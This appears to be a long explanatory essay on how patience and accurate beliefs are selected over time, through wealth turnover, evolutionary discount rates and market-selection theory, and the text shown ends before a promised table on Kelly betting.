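Wealth that accumulates for centuries also attracts the attention of governments. English monasteries had no heirs to divide their land, and gifts kept adding to it. Edward I restricted such gifts in 1279, and Henry VIII confiscated almost all the monasteries' land between 1536 and 1541.

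### A model of turnover

A small model shows how much these obstacles matter. Suppose the wealth of patient owners grows g = 2 percentage points a year faster than that of everyone else. An owner keeps a fortune for T years on average and then passes it to an ordinary heir, who is patient with probability q = 10%, whatever the previous owner was like. If patient owners hold a share p of all wealth, then

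$$\frac{dp}{dt} = g\,p(1-p) - \frac{p-q}{T}$$

The first term is the gain from faster growth, which disappears as p approaches 1 because there is nobody left to gain on. The second is turnover, which pulls the share back towards 10%. In the long run the two cancel, which gives a quadratic equation for p:

$$p^2 - \left(1-\frac{1}{gT}\right)p - \frac{q}{gT} = 0$$

| Average years before an heir takes over | Patient owners' long-run share of wealth |
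|---|---|
| 30 | 19% |
| 60 | 38% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 200 | 78% |
| 500 | 91% |

If each fortune gets a new owner every 30 years, the 10% of owners who are patient hold 19% of the wealth. So when fortunes change hands every generation, we should expect roughly the kind of modest link between patience and wealth seen in Denmark. If fortunes get a new owner only every 500 years, patient owners eventually hold almost all the wealth, and starting from 10% of it, they have half after about 120 years.

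An "heir" in this model can be anyone who takes over the money and has ordinary preferences, such as a new board of trustees or a government that seizes it. If each of these two takeovers has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, T is only 100 years, even if the founder intended the fund to last forever.

The long-run share depends only on the patient owners' growth advantage, g, multiplied by the time between heirs, T, so halving either has the same effect. A flat tax on all wealth changes neither, because it slows every fortune equally. A progressive tax that cut the advantage from 2 points to 1 would reduce the patient share in the 500-year case from 91% to 82%.

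The most doubtful assumption is probably that patient owners' heirs are no more patient than anyone else's. If half of their heirs were patient, compared with a tenth of other people's, the patient share in the 30-year case would be 41%. So parents who pass on their patience, or choose patient heirs, can keep much of their advantage without living longer.

### If machines replace labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect fortunes to last much longer once machines can do all the work people do now. They begin with Thomas Piketty's claim, in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, that inequality tends to keep growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

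"Capital in the 22nd Century", by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past. Machines have needed workers, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. If robots no longer need workers, capital stays useful however much of it there is, and this limit disappears. Nearly everything would then belong to those who were richest when the change began, or their heirs, and among them to those who saved the most and invested for long-run growth.

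Trammell and Patel expect impatient heirs to become less of an obstacle. An heir who squanders a fortune today can still work and save, but if people could no longer earn wages, the family could never recover. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to invest more in ways to restrict how their descendants use the money. Trusts already do this to some extent, and AI agents may be easier to commit to a policy than human trustees. New entrepreneurs would also stop displacing old fortunes, because the entrepreneurs would be machines that someone already owns.

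They also expect taxes on capital to become harder to enforce, because a robot factory does not have to be near skilled workers. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor puts all returns into the other country, it will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

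They also argue that the 5% payout rule for American foundations would matter little if returns were many times higher. This is true of a foundation's absolute size, but its share of wealth depends on what other owners spend. If those owners have logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 1%, they spend 1% a year whatever the return, and the foundation falls behind by 4 percentage points a year. With γ = 2 and a return of 30%, they would spend 15.5%, and the rule would not matter.

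The critics doubt that property would stay so secure. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI becomes dominant but today's property law survives, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) discusses the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero. The claim matters because, if wages survive, heirs who squander a fortune can rebuild one, and people who inherit nothing can still save.

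A commenter on the essay predicts that AIs will own the capital and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. The commenter reasons that rapid change creates new forms of capital, which AIs will understand better than the people trying to invest in them. On this view, automation makes self-serving managers a greater danger to patient owners, whereas Trammell and Patel expect machines to make commitments easier to keep. The commenter also objects that the essay treats preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them. A family could therefore keep its fortune for centuries and still end up with heirs whose goals are quite different from its founder's.

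## What discount rate does reproduction select for?

Patience can also spread through reproduction, if parents pass it on to their children and patient people leave more descendants. But the most patient people do not always leave the most descendants. Children grow up and have children of their own, so a parent who has a small family early may end up with more descendants than one who waits and has a larger family.

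Suppose members of one lineage each have two children at the age of 20, and members of another each have three at the age of 40. For simplicity, each child has one parent and nobody dies young. At 40, a founder of the early lineage has four newborn grandchildren, while a founder of the late one has three newborn children. The early lineage grows by 3.5% a year and the late one by 2.7%. But if everyone has just one child, neither lineage grows, whatever age they have it.

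The biologist R. A. Fisher noticed in 1930 that a population's growth rate works like an interest rate on births. He also noticed that interest rates on money are higher than population growth rates, even those of thinly settled countries, as Collins recounts in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*. Later researchers have tried to explain the gap.

### Growth plus mortality

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive the general rule. Let $x_\tau$ be the expected number of births at age τ, S the chance of surviving from one year to the next, and φ the factor by which a lineage grows each year. Then φ solves

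$$1 = \sum_{\tau} x_\tau \left(\frac{S}{\varphi}\right)^{\tau}$$

A later birth counts for less because the parent may die first, and because each newborn is a smaller fraction of a population that has grown in the meantime. Selection favours the pattern of births with the highest φ, and therefore people who weigh early and late births in the same way as this equation. Their discount rate is

$$\rho = \ln\varphi - \ln S$$

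which is the population growth rate plus the death rate. If the population grows by 1% a year and 2% of people die, the favoured rate is about 3%, and postponing a birth by ten years pays only if it brings at least 1.35 births instead.

A higher death rate does not by itself raise the favoured discount rate, which is the sum of the death rate and the population growth rate. If births at each age stay the same, each extra percentage point of mortality lowers population growth by one point, so the sum does not change. It always equals the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died.

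Robson and Samuelson think evolution gave people preferences about food, shelter and status that reflect how these things affected reproduction. They do not assume that people calculate any of this. The discount rate for births carries over to consumption most easily if births at each age depend mainly on consumption at that age.

### Saving for later generations

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, studied how selection shapes saving between generations. In their model, the population reaches the largest size the environment can sustain, and everyone ends up with the preferences with the highest biological fitness. These people save at the golden-rule level, which gives the highest lasting consumption per head.

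Suppose the population grows at rate n and each person works with capital k, which produces f(k). If capital doesn't wear out, keeping capital per person constant takes nk of new capital per person each year, so consumption per person is f(k) − nk. Consumption per person is highest when one more unit of capital adds n to output, so the interest rate equals the population growth rate.

Hansson and Stuart describe people who follow this rule as giving equal weight to the satisfaction per head of every generation. In effect, these people discount resources at the rate of population growth, because a growing family has to share its savings among more people. If the family grows by 1% a year, its savings must also grow by 1% a year for each descendant to receive as much as the saver gave up. If the population is constant, these people do not discount resources.

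Collins (2013) reports in *Natural selection and saving* that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate the rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins points out that the upper end assumes preferences evolve fast enough to keep up with a few centuries of growth. Western countries also save much less than the golden rule requires.

### Half of a parent's genes

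Hansson and Stuart treat children as genetic copies of their parents. Rogers drops this assumption in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). He considers a rare gene that makes a mother give up resources so that her daughter can have more later. The daughter has a one in two chance of carrying the gene, so the gene spreads only if she gains at least twice what her mother loses.

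To turn this into an interest rate, Rogers compared mother and daughter at the same age. If a mother gives something up at 28 and her daughter gets the return at 28, both have the same prospects of further children, so the effects of age cancel out. With T for the length of a generation and i for the interest rate at which the gift breaks even,

$$e^{iT} = 2e^{nT}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad i = \frac{\ln 2}{T} + n$$

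If a generation lasts 28 years and the population is constant, the discount rate i is 0.693/28, or about 2.5% a year. Rogers got 2.4% using a generation of 28.9 years, based on data from Taiwan in 1906. Grandchildren have a one-in-four chance of carrying the gene but arrive two generations later, so the yearly rate is the same for them.

Rogers set n, the population growth rate, to zero because human populations hardly grew until the last few centuries, and he thought preferences evolve too slowly to have adjusted since. He argued that the long-run interest rate after inflation should therefore stay near 2%, and thought this fitted the evidence reasonably well.

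Over shorter delays, his predictions depend on age. Using birth records from 19th-century Utah, he calculated that a 20-year-old woman should discount a five-year delay at 5.9% a year but a 20-year delay at only 3.2%. In his calculations, young adults are the least patient. Other papers find different patterns. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped over life, with the lowest rates in the middle. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) finds that the young may well be too impatient and the old too patient.

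The 2.5% figure has a more serious problem. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, agree that relatedness matters but deny that it implies any particular interest rate. Rogers's equation holds only if mothers actually make the kind of gift he describes, and different gifts of that kind break even at different rates. A 20-year-old who saves for her newborn daughter's twentieth birthday breaks even at 3.5% a year, while a 30-year-old who saves for her newborn daughter's thirtieth breaks even at 2.3%. If the interest rate is 2.5%, the 20-year-old should give nothing and the 30-year-old should give as much as she can.

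Robson and Szentes built an example in which mothers do save for their daughters, but the daughters use the money at a younger age than their mothers gave it. The return that mothers require then depends on both the factor of two and how much consumption improves survival at each age. They also object that Rogers counted all children of the same age as equally valuable to a lineage, although those who receive larger gifts are more likely to survive. In their example, his method leads to too little saving. He also ignored the chance that a daughter dies before her gift arrives.

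The factor of two is therefore much more certain than the yearly rate. Selection makes parents discount benefits to their children because of the genes they do not share, but the 2.5% rate applies to only one kind of gift.

### Disasters that hit everyone

These rates are all low compared with those researchers measure. Robson and Samuelson cite yearly death rates among hunter-gatherers of 1% at age ten and 4% at age sixty. With population growth near zero, these imply discount rates of 1% to 4%, whereas estimates for people today run as high as 12% to 20%.

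They argue that shared risk explains some of the difference. Early reproducers increase in number relative to late reproducers in ordinary years, when the population may be growing quickly. A famine that kills the same fraction of people at every age does not reverse that increase, because it leaves the ratio of early to late reproducers unchanged.

For example, suppose that in ordinary years 2% of people die and the population grows by 2%. About once a century, a disaster kills 86% of those who would otherwise have survived the year. The long-run growth rate is then zero and average mortality is about 2.9% a year, so the simple rule suggests a discount rate of 2.9%. But selection favours the rate that suits ordinary years, which is 4%. If survival $\tilde S$ varies from year to year and λ is the factor by which the population grows in the long run,

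$$\rho = \ln\lambda - E[\ln\tilde S] \;>\; \ln\lambda - \ln E[\tilde S]$$

The right-hand side is the simple rule. The gap has the same cause as the one between a gambler's average return and long-run growth rate. (Shared risk also affects which attitudes to risk survive.)

Shared risk probably explains only a small part of the gap between people's discount rates and the rates that growth and mortality can justify, though Robson and Samuelson think it resolves the puzzle. In their model, the favoured rate cannot exceed the growth rate of a population in which nobody dies, which is limited by human fertility. If every woman had ten children, five of them daughters, at an average age of 30, that population would grow by only about 5.4% a year. Shared risk could therefore account for a discount rate of 4% or 5%, but not one of 12% or more. Shortage of cash, as after the droughts in Vietnam and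 Ethiopia, may explain some of the rest.

In their model, discount rates can also change with age. The favoured rate may fall with age if disasters affect some ages more than others, or rise if the risk to infants depends on their parents' age.

### Crop yields and patience

This is hard to test directly because nobody recorded the discount rates of our ancestors. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, looked for indirect evidence in modern populations. In their model, some people hunt, gather or farm for an immediate return, while others plant crops and wait for a larger harvest. Those who wait have more food and more surviving children, who inherit their patience. Planters also learn to be more patient when the harvest is good. Places where planting yielded more should therefore have more patient people today.

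To measure how much people could gain from planting, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories each patch of land *could* yield under simple, rain-fed farming, given its climate. They didn't use actual harvests because patient people may farm better. They found that countries with a potential yield one standard deviation higher score about half a standard deviation higher on an index of long-term orientation. They controlled for latitude, elevation, distance to navigable water and how long ago farming began, among other things.

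Fertile places might still differ from others in some way that the controls miss. To address this, Galor and Özak used the exchange of crops between the Old World and the New after 1500. A new crop raised a region's potential yield only if it could produce more calories than the best crop already there. They argue that the size of this gain was effectively random among regions with similar yields before 1500. Regions that gained more are more oriented to the long term today. They also accounted for migration between countries since 1500, so they think it unlikely that patient people simply moved to the better land.

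Among children of immigrants living in the same country, those whose parents came from places with higher potential crop yields were more oriented to the long term, even though they had not grown up there. This suggests that families pass on the patience that the land once encouraged. The link also seems specific to patience, since potential yield had little effect on trust or individualism.

This is good evidence that the returns to waiting can shape patience for centuries, but it does not show which discount rate selection favours. The survey measures do not give a yearly rate, and the results could reflect differences in the number of children, learning, or both. The model also assumes that everyone has children at the same age, so it leaves out the main reproductive disadvantage of patience, which is that people who plant fall behind by having children later.

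### Units that take long views

Hanson thinks that competition will eventually produce much more patience than there is now. In *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes history as a fierce contest to control the distant future that has nevertheless produced almost entirely short-term behaviour. His explanation is again that long plans are hard to carry out. Predators plan over part of a chase. Farmers slowly learned to plan a year ahead. Organisations today can manage modest plans of a few years but do badly at longer ones. Hanson expects that if competition lasts long enough, it will come to be dominated by families, firms, nations or other units that can plan further ahead.

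The risk of losing a patient fund plays the same role here as the death rate in Robson and Samuelson's rule. If many organisations earn 5% a year and reinvest it all, but each year 6% of them lose everything, their total wealth shrinks by about 1% a year, however patient they are.

Hanson blames poor planning partly on incentives. A failed five-year plan can ruin its author's career, but the author of a fifty-year plan may have a long career before anyone learns that it failed. He suggests experimenting with prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. He also suggests freeing some organisations from tight human control and letting competition select those that take the longest views, though he is uneasy about creating powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of living people.

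His evidence is a short list of steps from hunting to modern organisations, and it shows that people became better *able* to plan. A firm with better records and forecasts can plan further ahead even if nobody in it cares more about the distant future. So the trend may continue without lowering discount rates.

Hanson has a separate reason to expect lower discount rates. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), a message to a mailing list, he predicted that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would win out as people found other ways of passing on information than through sex. If a unit copies itself whole, its offspring share everything with it, and the factor of two disappears. (He credited this factor to Hansson and Stuart, but it is Rogers's result.)

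Copying removes only the part of the discount rate that comes from sex, while growth and mortality still raise the rate. If a population of exact copies doubles every ten years, growth alone favours a discount rate of 6.9% a year, much higher than Rogers's 2.5%. The same would apply to settlers who multiply as they spread between stars, as in Hanson's work on interstellar colonies. Exact copies would therefore become very patient only if they rarely died and their numbers had stopped growing quickly. A commenter on *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* adds that ageing explains most discounting, and that asexual creatures age too.

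### What heirs must inherit, and for how long

Savings help patience to spread only if the heirs who receive them are patient too, which is why the half matters in Rogers's formula. If heirs share a rare preference with probability q, by whatever route, the break-even rate becomes

$$i = \frac{-\ln q}{T} + n$$

With generations of 28 years and a constant population, this gives a discount rate of 8.2% a year if one in ten heirs shares the preference, 2.5% if half do, and 0.4% if nine in ten do. Selection would therefore favour much more patience in a religious order or firm that reliably chose like-minded successors than in a family that relied on its genes.

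Selection also takes time. In Galor and Özak's model, the ratio of patient to impatient people is multiplied each generation by the ratio of children per patient person to children per impatient person. The next table shows how long patient people would take to grow from 1% of a population to half of it. The last two columns assume that only a quarter of children take after their parents, while the rest acquire their level of patience from the population at large.

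| Extra surviving children of patient people | Generations if all children inherit | Years | Generations if a quarter inherit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 13,000 | 1,840 | 52,000 |
| 5% | 94 | 2,600 | 370 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 48 | 1,350 | 190 | 5,300 |

These periods are short compared with the history of our species, but long compared with the five centuries, or about 18 generations, since crops began to cross the Atlantic. If patient people began as half the population and had 10% more children, 18 generations would raise their share to 85% with perfect inheritance, but only to about 60% if a quarter of children took after their parents. So unless patient people had many more surviving children, learning probably caused much of the change that Galor and Özak found after 1500.

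The reproductive advantage of patience must also last. Galor and Özak assume that people with more resources raise more children, as was common in farming societies before industrialization. Where richer people no longer have larger families, patience can still make a family richer without making it larger.

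## Do markets drive out traders with wrong beliefs?

A patient saver who misjudges the odds can end up richer than an impatient one who judges them correctly. So to know which preferences survive in a market, we also need to know how much wealth people lose by holding wrong beliefs. According to the market selection hypothesis, trading moves wealth to people with more accurate beliefs until the others have almost none. If that were always true, patience would determine who survives only among people whose beliefs were equally accurate.

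### Optimists who earn more

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) challenged the hypothesis that markets drive out traders with wrong beliefs. Its model includes "noise traders", people who act on worthless tips as if they were information. People in the model buy assets when young and sell them when old. They can choose between two assets that pay the same certain dividend. The first always sells for one unit of goods, while the second is in fixed supply, so its price depends on demand.

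The noise traders' opinion of the second asset changes at random. When they are pessimistic and its price is low, an informed investor would like to buy a lot of it, but the noise traders may be even more pessimistic when the investor has to sell. This makes the asset risky even though its dividend is certain, so informed investors hold it only if it is cheap enough to give a higher average return. Noise traders who are usually optimistic hold more of it, so they can earn more than informed investors by bearing a risk they create themselves.

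Traders with wrong beliefs earn more than informed investors only if they are moderately optimistic. If their opinions are right on average, they earn less, because they buy most when the price is high. If they are wildly optimistic, they push the price up so far that the extra return disappears.

In the basic model, every generation contains the same proportion of noise traders, so their higher returns can't increase their share of wealth. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) therefore models how wealth accumulates. Its noise traders misjudge how risky an asset is. They take too much risk and consume more than rational investors, yet the probability that they eventually hold a high share of all wealth is close to one.

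A mistaken belief can make a cautious investor's wealth grow faster by leading them to take more risk. Suppose shares return an average of 5 percentage points a year more than cash, with a volatility of 20%. An investor with risk aversion γ = 4 who knows this puts 31% of their wealth into shares. Another investor with the same γ who thinks the variance is half its true value puts in 62%. The second investor's wealth grows about 1 percentage point a year faster in the long run.

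Blume and Easley point out that the second model takes prices as given, so its investors are not really trading with one another. If noise traders came to own most of the wealth, prices would reflect their mistaken beliefs, which informed investors might be able to exploit.

Blume and Easley also reject De Long and colleagues' argument that a lucky few noise traders would get rich fast enough to raise the whole group's share of wealth, even as the typical noise trader's share falls. They tested this with traders who each bet on their own coin. Suppose the coins land heads 60% of the time and a correct bet pays double. An informed trader with logarithmic utility bets 60% of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails. This trader gains 4% a toss on average and has a long-run growth rate of 2%. A trader who believes the chance of heads is 80% gains 12% a toss on average, but has a long-run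 growth rate of −8.5%.

The average wealth of the overconfident group keeps up with that 12% only if some members have thrown heads about 86% of the time. About one trader in 75 million has done so after 100 tosses, and about one in 10⁷⁰ after 1,000. Any finite group therefore eventually has no members this lucky, and its share of wealth goes to zero.

### The theorem for complete markets

The market selection hypothesis has much stronger support in models where traders set prices by trading with each other. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if markets are complete, traders have equal discount rates and some traders have correct beliefs, then only traders whose beliefs become correct survive. In 2006, Blume and Easley showed that with complete markets and bounded total resources, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives.

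The proof extends the comparison of patient and impatient households. Take traders A and B with discount factors $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$. Let $p_A(h_t)$ be the probability that A assigned at the start to the events that actually happened up to time t, and $p_B(h_t)$ the probability that B assigned. If they can trade claims on every event, then

$$\frac{u_A'(c_A)}{u_B'(c_B)} = k\left(\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}\right)^{t}\frac{p_B(h_t)}{p_A(h_t)}$$

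where k is a constant. The last fraction is new. People buy more consumption for events that they think likely, so a trader who gave a low probability to what actually happened has little left.

Suppose the same odds apply independently in every period. Write $p_s$ for the true chance of outcome s and $q_s$ for the chance that a trader gives it. Taking logarithms, dividing by t and applying the law of large numbers gives

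$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{u_A'(c_A)}{u_B'(c_B)} \;\longrightarrow\; (\rho_A + I_A) - (\rho_B + I_B), \qquad I = \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

Here ρ is the continuously compounded discount rate, −ln β. The quantity I is the *relative entropy* of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise, and it measures what the error costs per period. The sum ρ + I is the trader's survival index. (Blume and Easley use the opposite sign, so in their papers the trader with the highest index survives.)

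If A has the higher index, the ratio on the left grows without limit. Since total resources are bounded, A's consumption must go to zero, for the same reason the impatient household's did.

As in that case, attitudes to risk affect only how long this takes. They would matter more if total resources grew without limit, because the value B places on an extra unit could then fall to zero. They also matter if everyone must save the same fraction of their wealth. Blume and Easley found in 1992 that investors with logarithmic utility and accurate beliefs win under that condition.

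### How much patience makes up for an error

Suppose traders bet once a year on the toss of a fair coin. One trader has a discount rate of 3% and knows that the coin is fair. The table shows how patient a trader with wrong beliefs must be to outlast this rival.

| Believed chance of heads | Cost of the error per toss | Discount rate needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02% | below 2.98% |
| 55% | 0.50% | below 2.50% |
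| 60% | 2.04% | below 0.96% |
| 70% | 8.7% | impossible without a negative rate |

Doubling the error in a trader's beliefs roughly quadruples the amount it adds to the survival index, so small errors hardly matter and large ones are ruinous. A trader who believes the chance of heads is 60% and has a discount rate of 0.5% has an index of 2.54%. This is lower than the rival's 3%, so the trader eventually owns nearly everything. The price of a claim on heads then settles at 60% of the combined price of claims on heads and tails, even though the rival knew the true chance from the beginning.

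The patient trader can take a long time to win out, because for many generations luck matters more than the difference in survival index. With logarithmic utility, the ratio of the patient trader's wealth to the rival's grows by only 0.46% a year on average, while each toss raises or cuts it by 20%. If the two start with equal wealth, the patient trader has a 62% chance of being ahead after 100 years, 77% after 1,000 and 94% after 5,000.

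The result also depends on how often they bet. If they tossed the coin every month, the error would cost about 24% a year, and no discount rate above zero could make up for it. Patience can therefore make up for a mistake about rare events much more easily than for one a trader acts on every day.

### Prices and leaders

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) use traders with logarithmic utility and equal discount rates to show how prices change as wealth moves. The price of a claim on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If two equally rich traders put the chance of heads at 50% and 60%, the price is 0.55. A head raises the second trader's share of the wealth to 54.5% and the price to 0.555, while a tail lowers them to 44.4% and 0.544.

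These are the numbers that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, would give someone who started out thinking 50% and 60% equally plausible. Prices adjust to the evidence in this way even if no trader ever changes their mind, but they can converge only to beliefs that some trader already holds. If nobody's beliefs are correct, and one trader's are closest to the truth in relative entropy, prices converge to that trader's beliefs.

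Two traders can also be equally wrong about a fair coin, for example if one thinks the chance of heads is 60% and the other thinks it is 40%. Their shares of the wealth depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. When heads are ahead by ten, the first trader has 98% of the wealth, and when tails are ahead by ten, the second does. Both traders survive forever, each repeatedly comes to own almost everything, and the price of a bet on heads keeps moving between 0.4 and 0.6.

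Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, shows that a newcomer who always copies whoever has done best so far is ruined in such a market, even if trading costs nothing. The copier switches to a new leader only after that trader has overtaken the old one, and so follows the old leader while they are losing ground. These losses add up each time the lead changes. This can't be seen by comparing traders two at a time, because no single rival does consistently better than the copier. Massari proves that when discount rates are equal, a trader vanishes exactly when their beliefs are less accurate than the Bayesian average of everyone's beliefs.

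Competition also drives out some traders who don't commit to a single set of odds. In a 2008 model by Condie, which Blume and Easley summarise, some traders consider a range of possible odds and judge each portfolio by the odds in that range that are worst for it. If the economy's total resources are risky and the true odds lie inside the range, these traders don't survive against traders with accurate beliefs. If total resources are certain, they can survive by holding a riskless portfolio, but then they don't affect prices.

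### When traders cannot make the bet

The theorem requires a market in which accurate traders can bet against every mistake. Blume and Easley constructed an example without such a market. Two traders can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles their money every period. One trader knows this, while the other is sure that the asset will triple their money. Both have γ = ½ and the same discount factor.

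Given these preferences, the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both get the same return, so the optimist's wealth relative to the accurate trader's grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the optimist is 58 times as rich after ten periods. The accurate trader makes no mistake, but their share of the pair's wealth still shrinks toward zero because no one sells a claim that pays off when the asset fails to triple.

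Optimism helps here only because γ is below 1. With logarithmic utility, the expected return doesn't affect how much people save, so the two traders would stay equally rich. With γ = 2, people who expect a high return save less, so the optimist would vanish. Attitudes to risk and willingness to shift consumption over time therefore affect survival when markets are incomplete, even if total resources are bounded. Blume and Easley admit that their example is contrived, but they cite work by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which a patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out of a market with only money and one risky asset.

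*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) gives a more general reason. If there are fewer securities than possible events, people with different beliefs can make the same trades. Suppose a boom, a normal year and a slump are equally likely. A bond always pays 1, and a share pays 2 in a boom, 1 in a normal year and nothing in a slump. Someone who will consume the same amount in all three cases values the share at one bond. So does someone in the same position who thinks the chances are 10%, 80% and 10%. The second person badly underestimates the risk of a slump, but makes the same trades and so loses nothing by the mistake. If people could also trade a claim that paid only in a slump, this person would sell it too cheaply and lose money.

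In that example the wrong beliefs do not affect prices. Coury and Sciubba also show that in some economies with two traders, a trader who is more impatient than the other and has wrong beliefs can survive and influence prices. They choose the impatient trader's beliefs so that this trader does not want to trade at the going prices, and therefore never loses anything to the accurate one. Their proof shows that such beliefs exist, but not that real people are likely to hold them.

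### An experiment

The optimist who outgrew an accurate trader and De Long's noise traders both invested more than their rivals. Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, tested in the laboratory whether people with wrong beliefs actually do this. Participants divided their wealth between consumption and two securities, whose values depended on a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The prize is behind the remaining door that the contestant did not pick two times out of three, but most people think both unopened doors are equally likely to hide it.

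In the main treatment, most participants had severely biased beliefs and consumed too much. The minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the best amount. Kendall and Oprea conclude that this strongly supports the market selection hypothesis, since biased traders lost wealth by saving too little as well as through their bets.

The bets alone could lose a trader a lot of money. If each of the two remaining doors had its own security, which paid out if the prize was behind that door, a trader with logarithmic utility who thought the doors equally likely would fall behind one with accurate beliefs by 5.7% a round. But the finding about saving may not apply to every bias. People who find a puzzle hard may also find it hard to plan their consumption, whereas an investor who is too confident about a particular share may save more to buy it.

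### Competition between ways of learning

Traders can also learn the odds. If all of them learn by Bayes' rule, those with more to learn lose wealth relative to the others. Suppose an event has three possible outcomes. One trader knows that two of them are equally likely and has to estimate only one probability, while another has to estimate two. Both eventually learn the truth, but by Blume and Easley's formula the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's grows roughly with the square root of time, about tenfold after 100 periods and a hundredfold after 10,000. With equal discount rates, the second trader vanishes, though far more slowly than someone who never learns.

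In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compare Bayesians with "no-regret" learners, algorithms from computer science that need no theory of what causes events. An investor's regret is the logarithm of the wealth that the best fixed portfolio, chosen with hindsight, would have produced, minus the logarithm of the investor's actual wealth. A no-regret learner's regret *per round* is guaranteed to go to zero.

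A no-regret learner can still fail to survive. Apart from a constant set by their starting wealth, the difference between two investors' regrets is the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth. An investor therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds a competitor's by more than some constant. A Bayesian who considers a finite list of possible odds, including the true ones, has bounded expected regret. A good no-regret learner's regret grows with the logarithm of time, so its share of wealth shrinks to zero when it competes with this Bayesian.

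But the Bayesian can lose this advantage if the true probability isn't on its list. If the coin is fair and the list includes only 55% and 65%, the Bayesian settles on 55% and forever loses about 0.5% a toss relative to an accurate trader. A no-regret learner whose wealth falls behind the accurate trader's by a factor of the square root of the number of tosses would overtake this Bayesian after about 640 tosses. Easley and colleagues show that even a Bayesian with the right list vanishes if it makes small random errors in weighing new evidence against old.

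They suggest two remedies. A Bayesian trader can keep a little weight on every possibility, which lets it recover if the odds change. It can also run a no-regret algorithm in the background and switch to that algorithm if its own results fall too far behind.

All these results assume that investors can bet on every outcome, ignore their own effect on prices and aim only to make their wealth grow as fast as possible. Except in the analysis of changing odds, they also assume that the true odds stay the same. Nobody in the model is impatient, so the results show which way of learning wins among equally patient investors, but not how much patience could make up for a bad way of learning.

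### Can irrational traders persist?

In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, Zhang (2026) argues that markets can support a stable mixture of rational and less rational traders. In his model, each type has an advantage when it is rare. Rational traders can profit from mispriced assets when many others are irrational, while irrational traders benefit from having many rational ones around, who make it easier to trade and keep prices close to what assets are worth. In his numerical example, in which trading rationally has an extra cost of 0.4, the rational share always settles at 37.5%.

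Algorithmic and AI trading could lower that cost. If rational trading cost no more than irrational trading, the rational share in the example would rise to 62.5%. Irrational traders would disappear only if rational trading became cheaper by 0.6. Zhang adds that if many traders used similar data and models, each type might start to harm the other. Which type then took over the whole market would depend on whether the rational share started above or below a threshold.

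These conclusions follow almost directly from the assumption that each type benefits from the other. The model has no prices or saving decisions, and Zhang does not test it against data. In Blume and Easley's logarithmic economy, by contrast, prices cancel out when we compare two traders' wealth, so an accurate trader's advantage does not depend on how many others are wrong.

If accuracy cost money, accurate traders' advantage could shrink as they became more common, because they would have fewer mistakes to profit from while their costs stayed the same. Blume and Easley cite a 2005 model by Sciubba in which informed traders have to buy their information and uninformed traders do not vanish.

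## Does the investor who maximises log wealth take over the market?

If markets are complete and total resources are bounded, attitudes to risk don't affect which traders survive. They do matter if all investors save the same fraction of their wealth. One investor's wealth can then outgrow another's only because of what they invest in, which depends on how much risk they will accept. Gambling theorists worked out which bets make wealth grow fastest, and economists applied the idea to markets decades later.

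### How much to bet on a favourable coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even money, so a gambler who stakes 10 ends up either 10 richer or 10 poorer. In every round the gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth on heads. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and tails by 1 − f, so the long-run growth rate is

$$g(f) = 0.6\,\ln(1+f) + 0.4\,\ln(1-f)$$

Slightly raising the fraction of wealth staked, f, adds growth at the rate 0.6/(1 + f) through heads and removes it at the rate 0.4/(1 − f) through tails. These rates are equal when f = 0.2, so the Kelly rule is to stake 20% of wealth. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1.

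Gamblers with other attitudes to risk choose other stakes. If γ is constant and the gambler knows the odds, the preferred stake is

$$f = \frac{p^{1/\gamma} - (1-p)^{1/\gamma}}{p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}}$$

which gives 2p − 1 when γ = 1. The table shows what happens to gamblers who start with 100.

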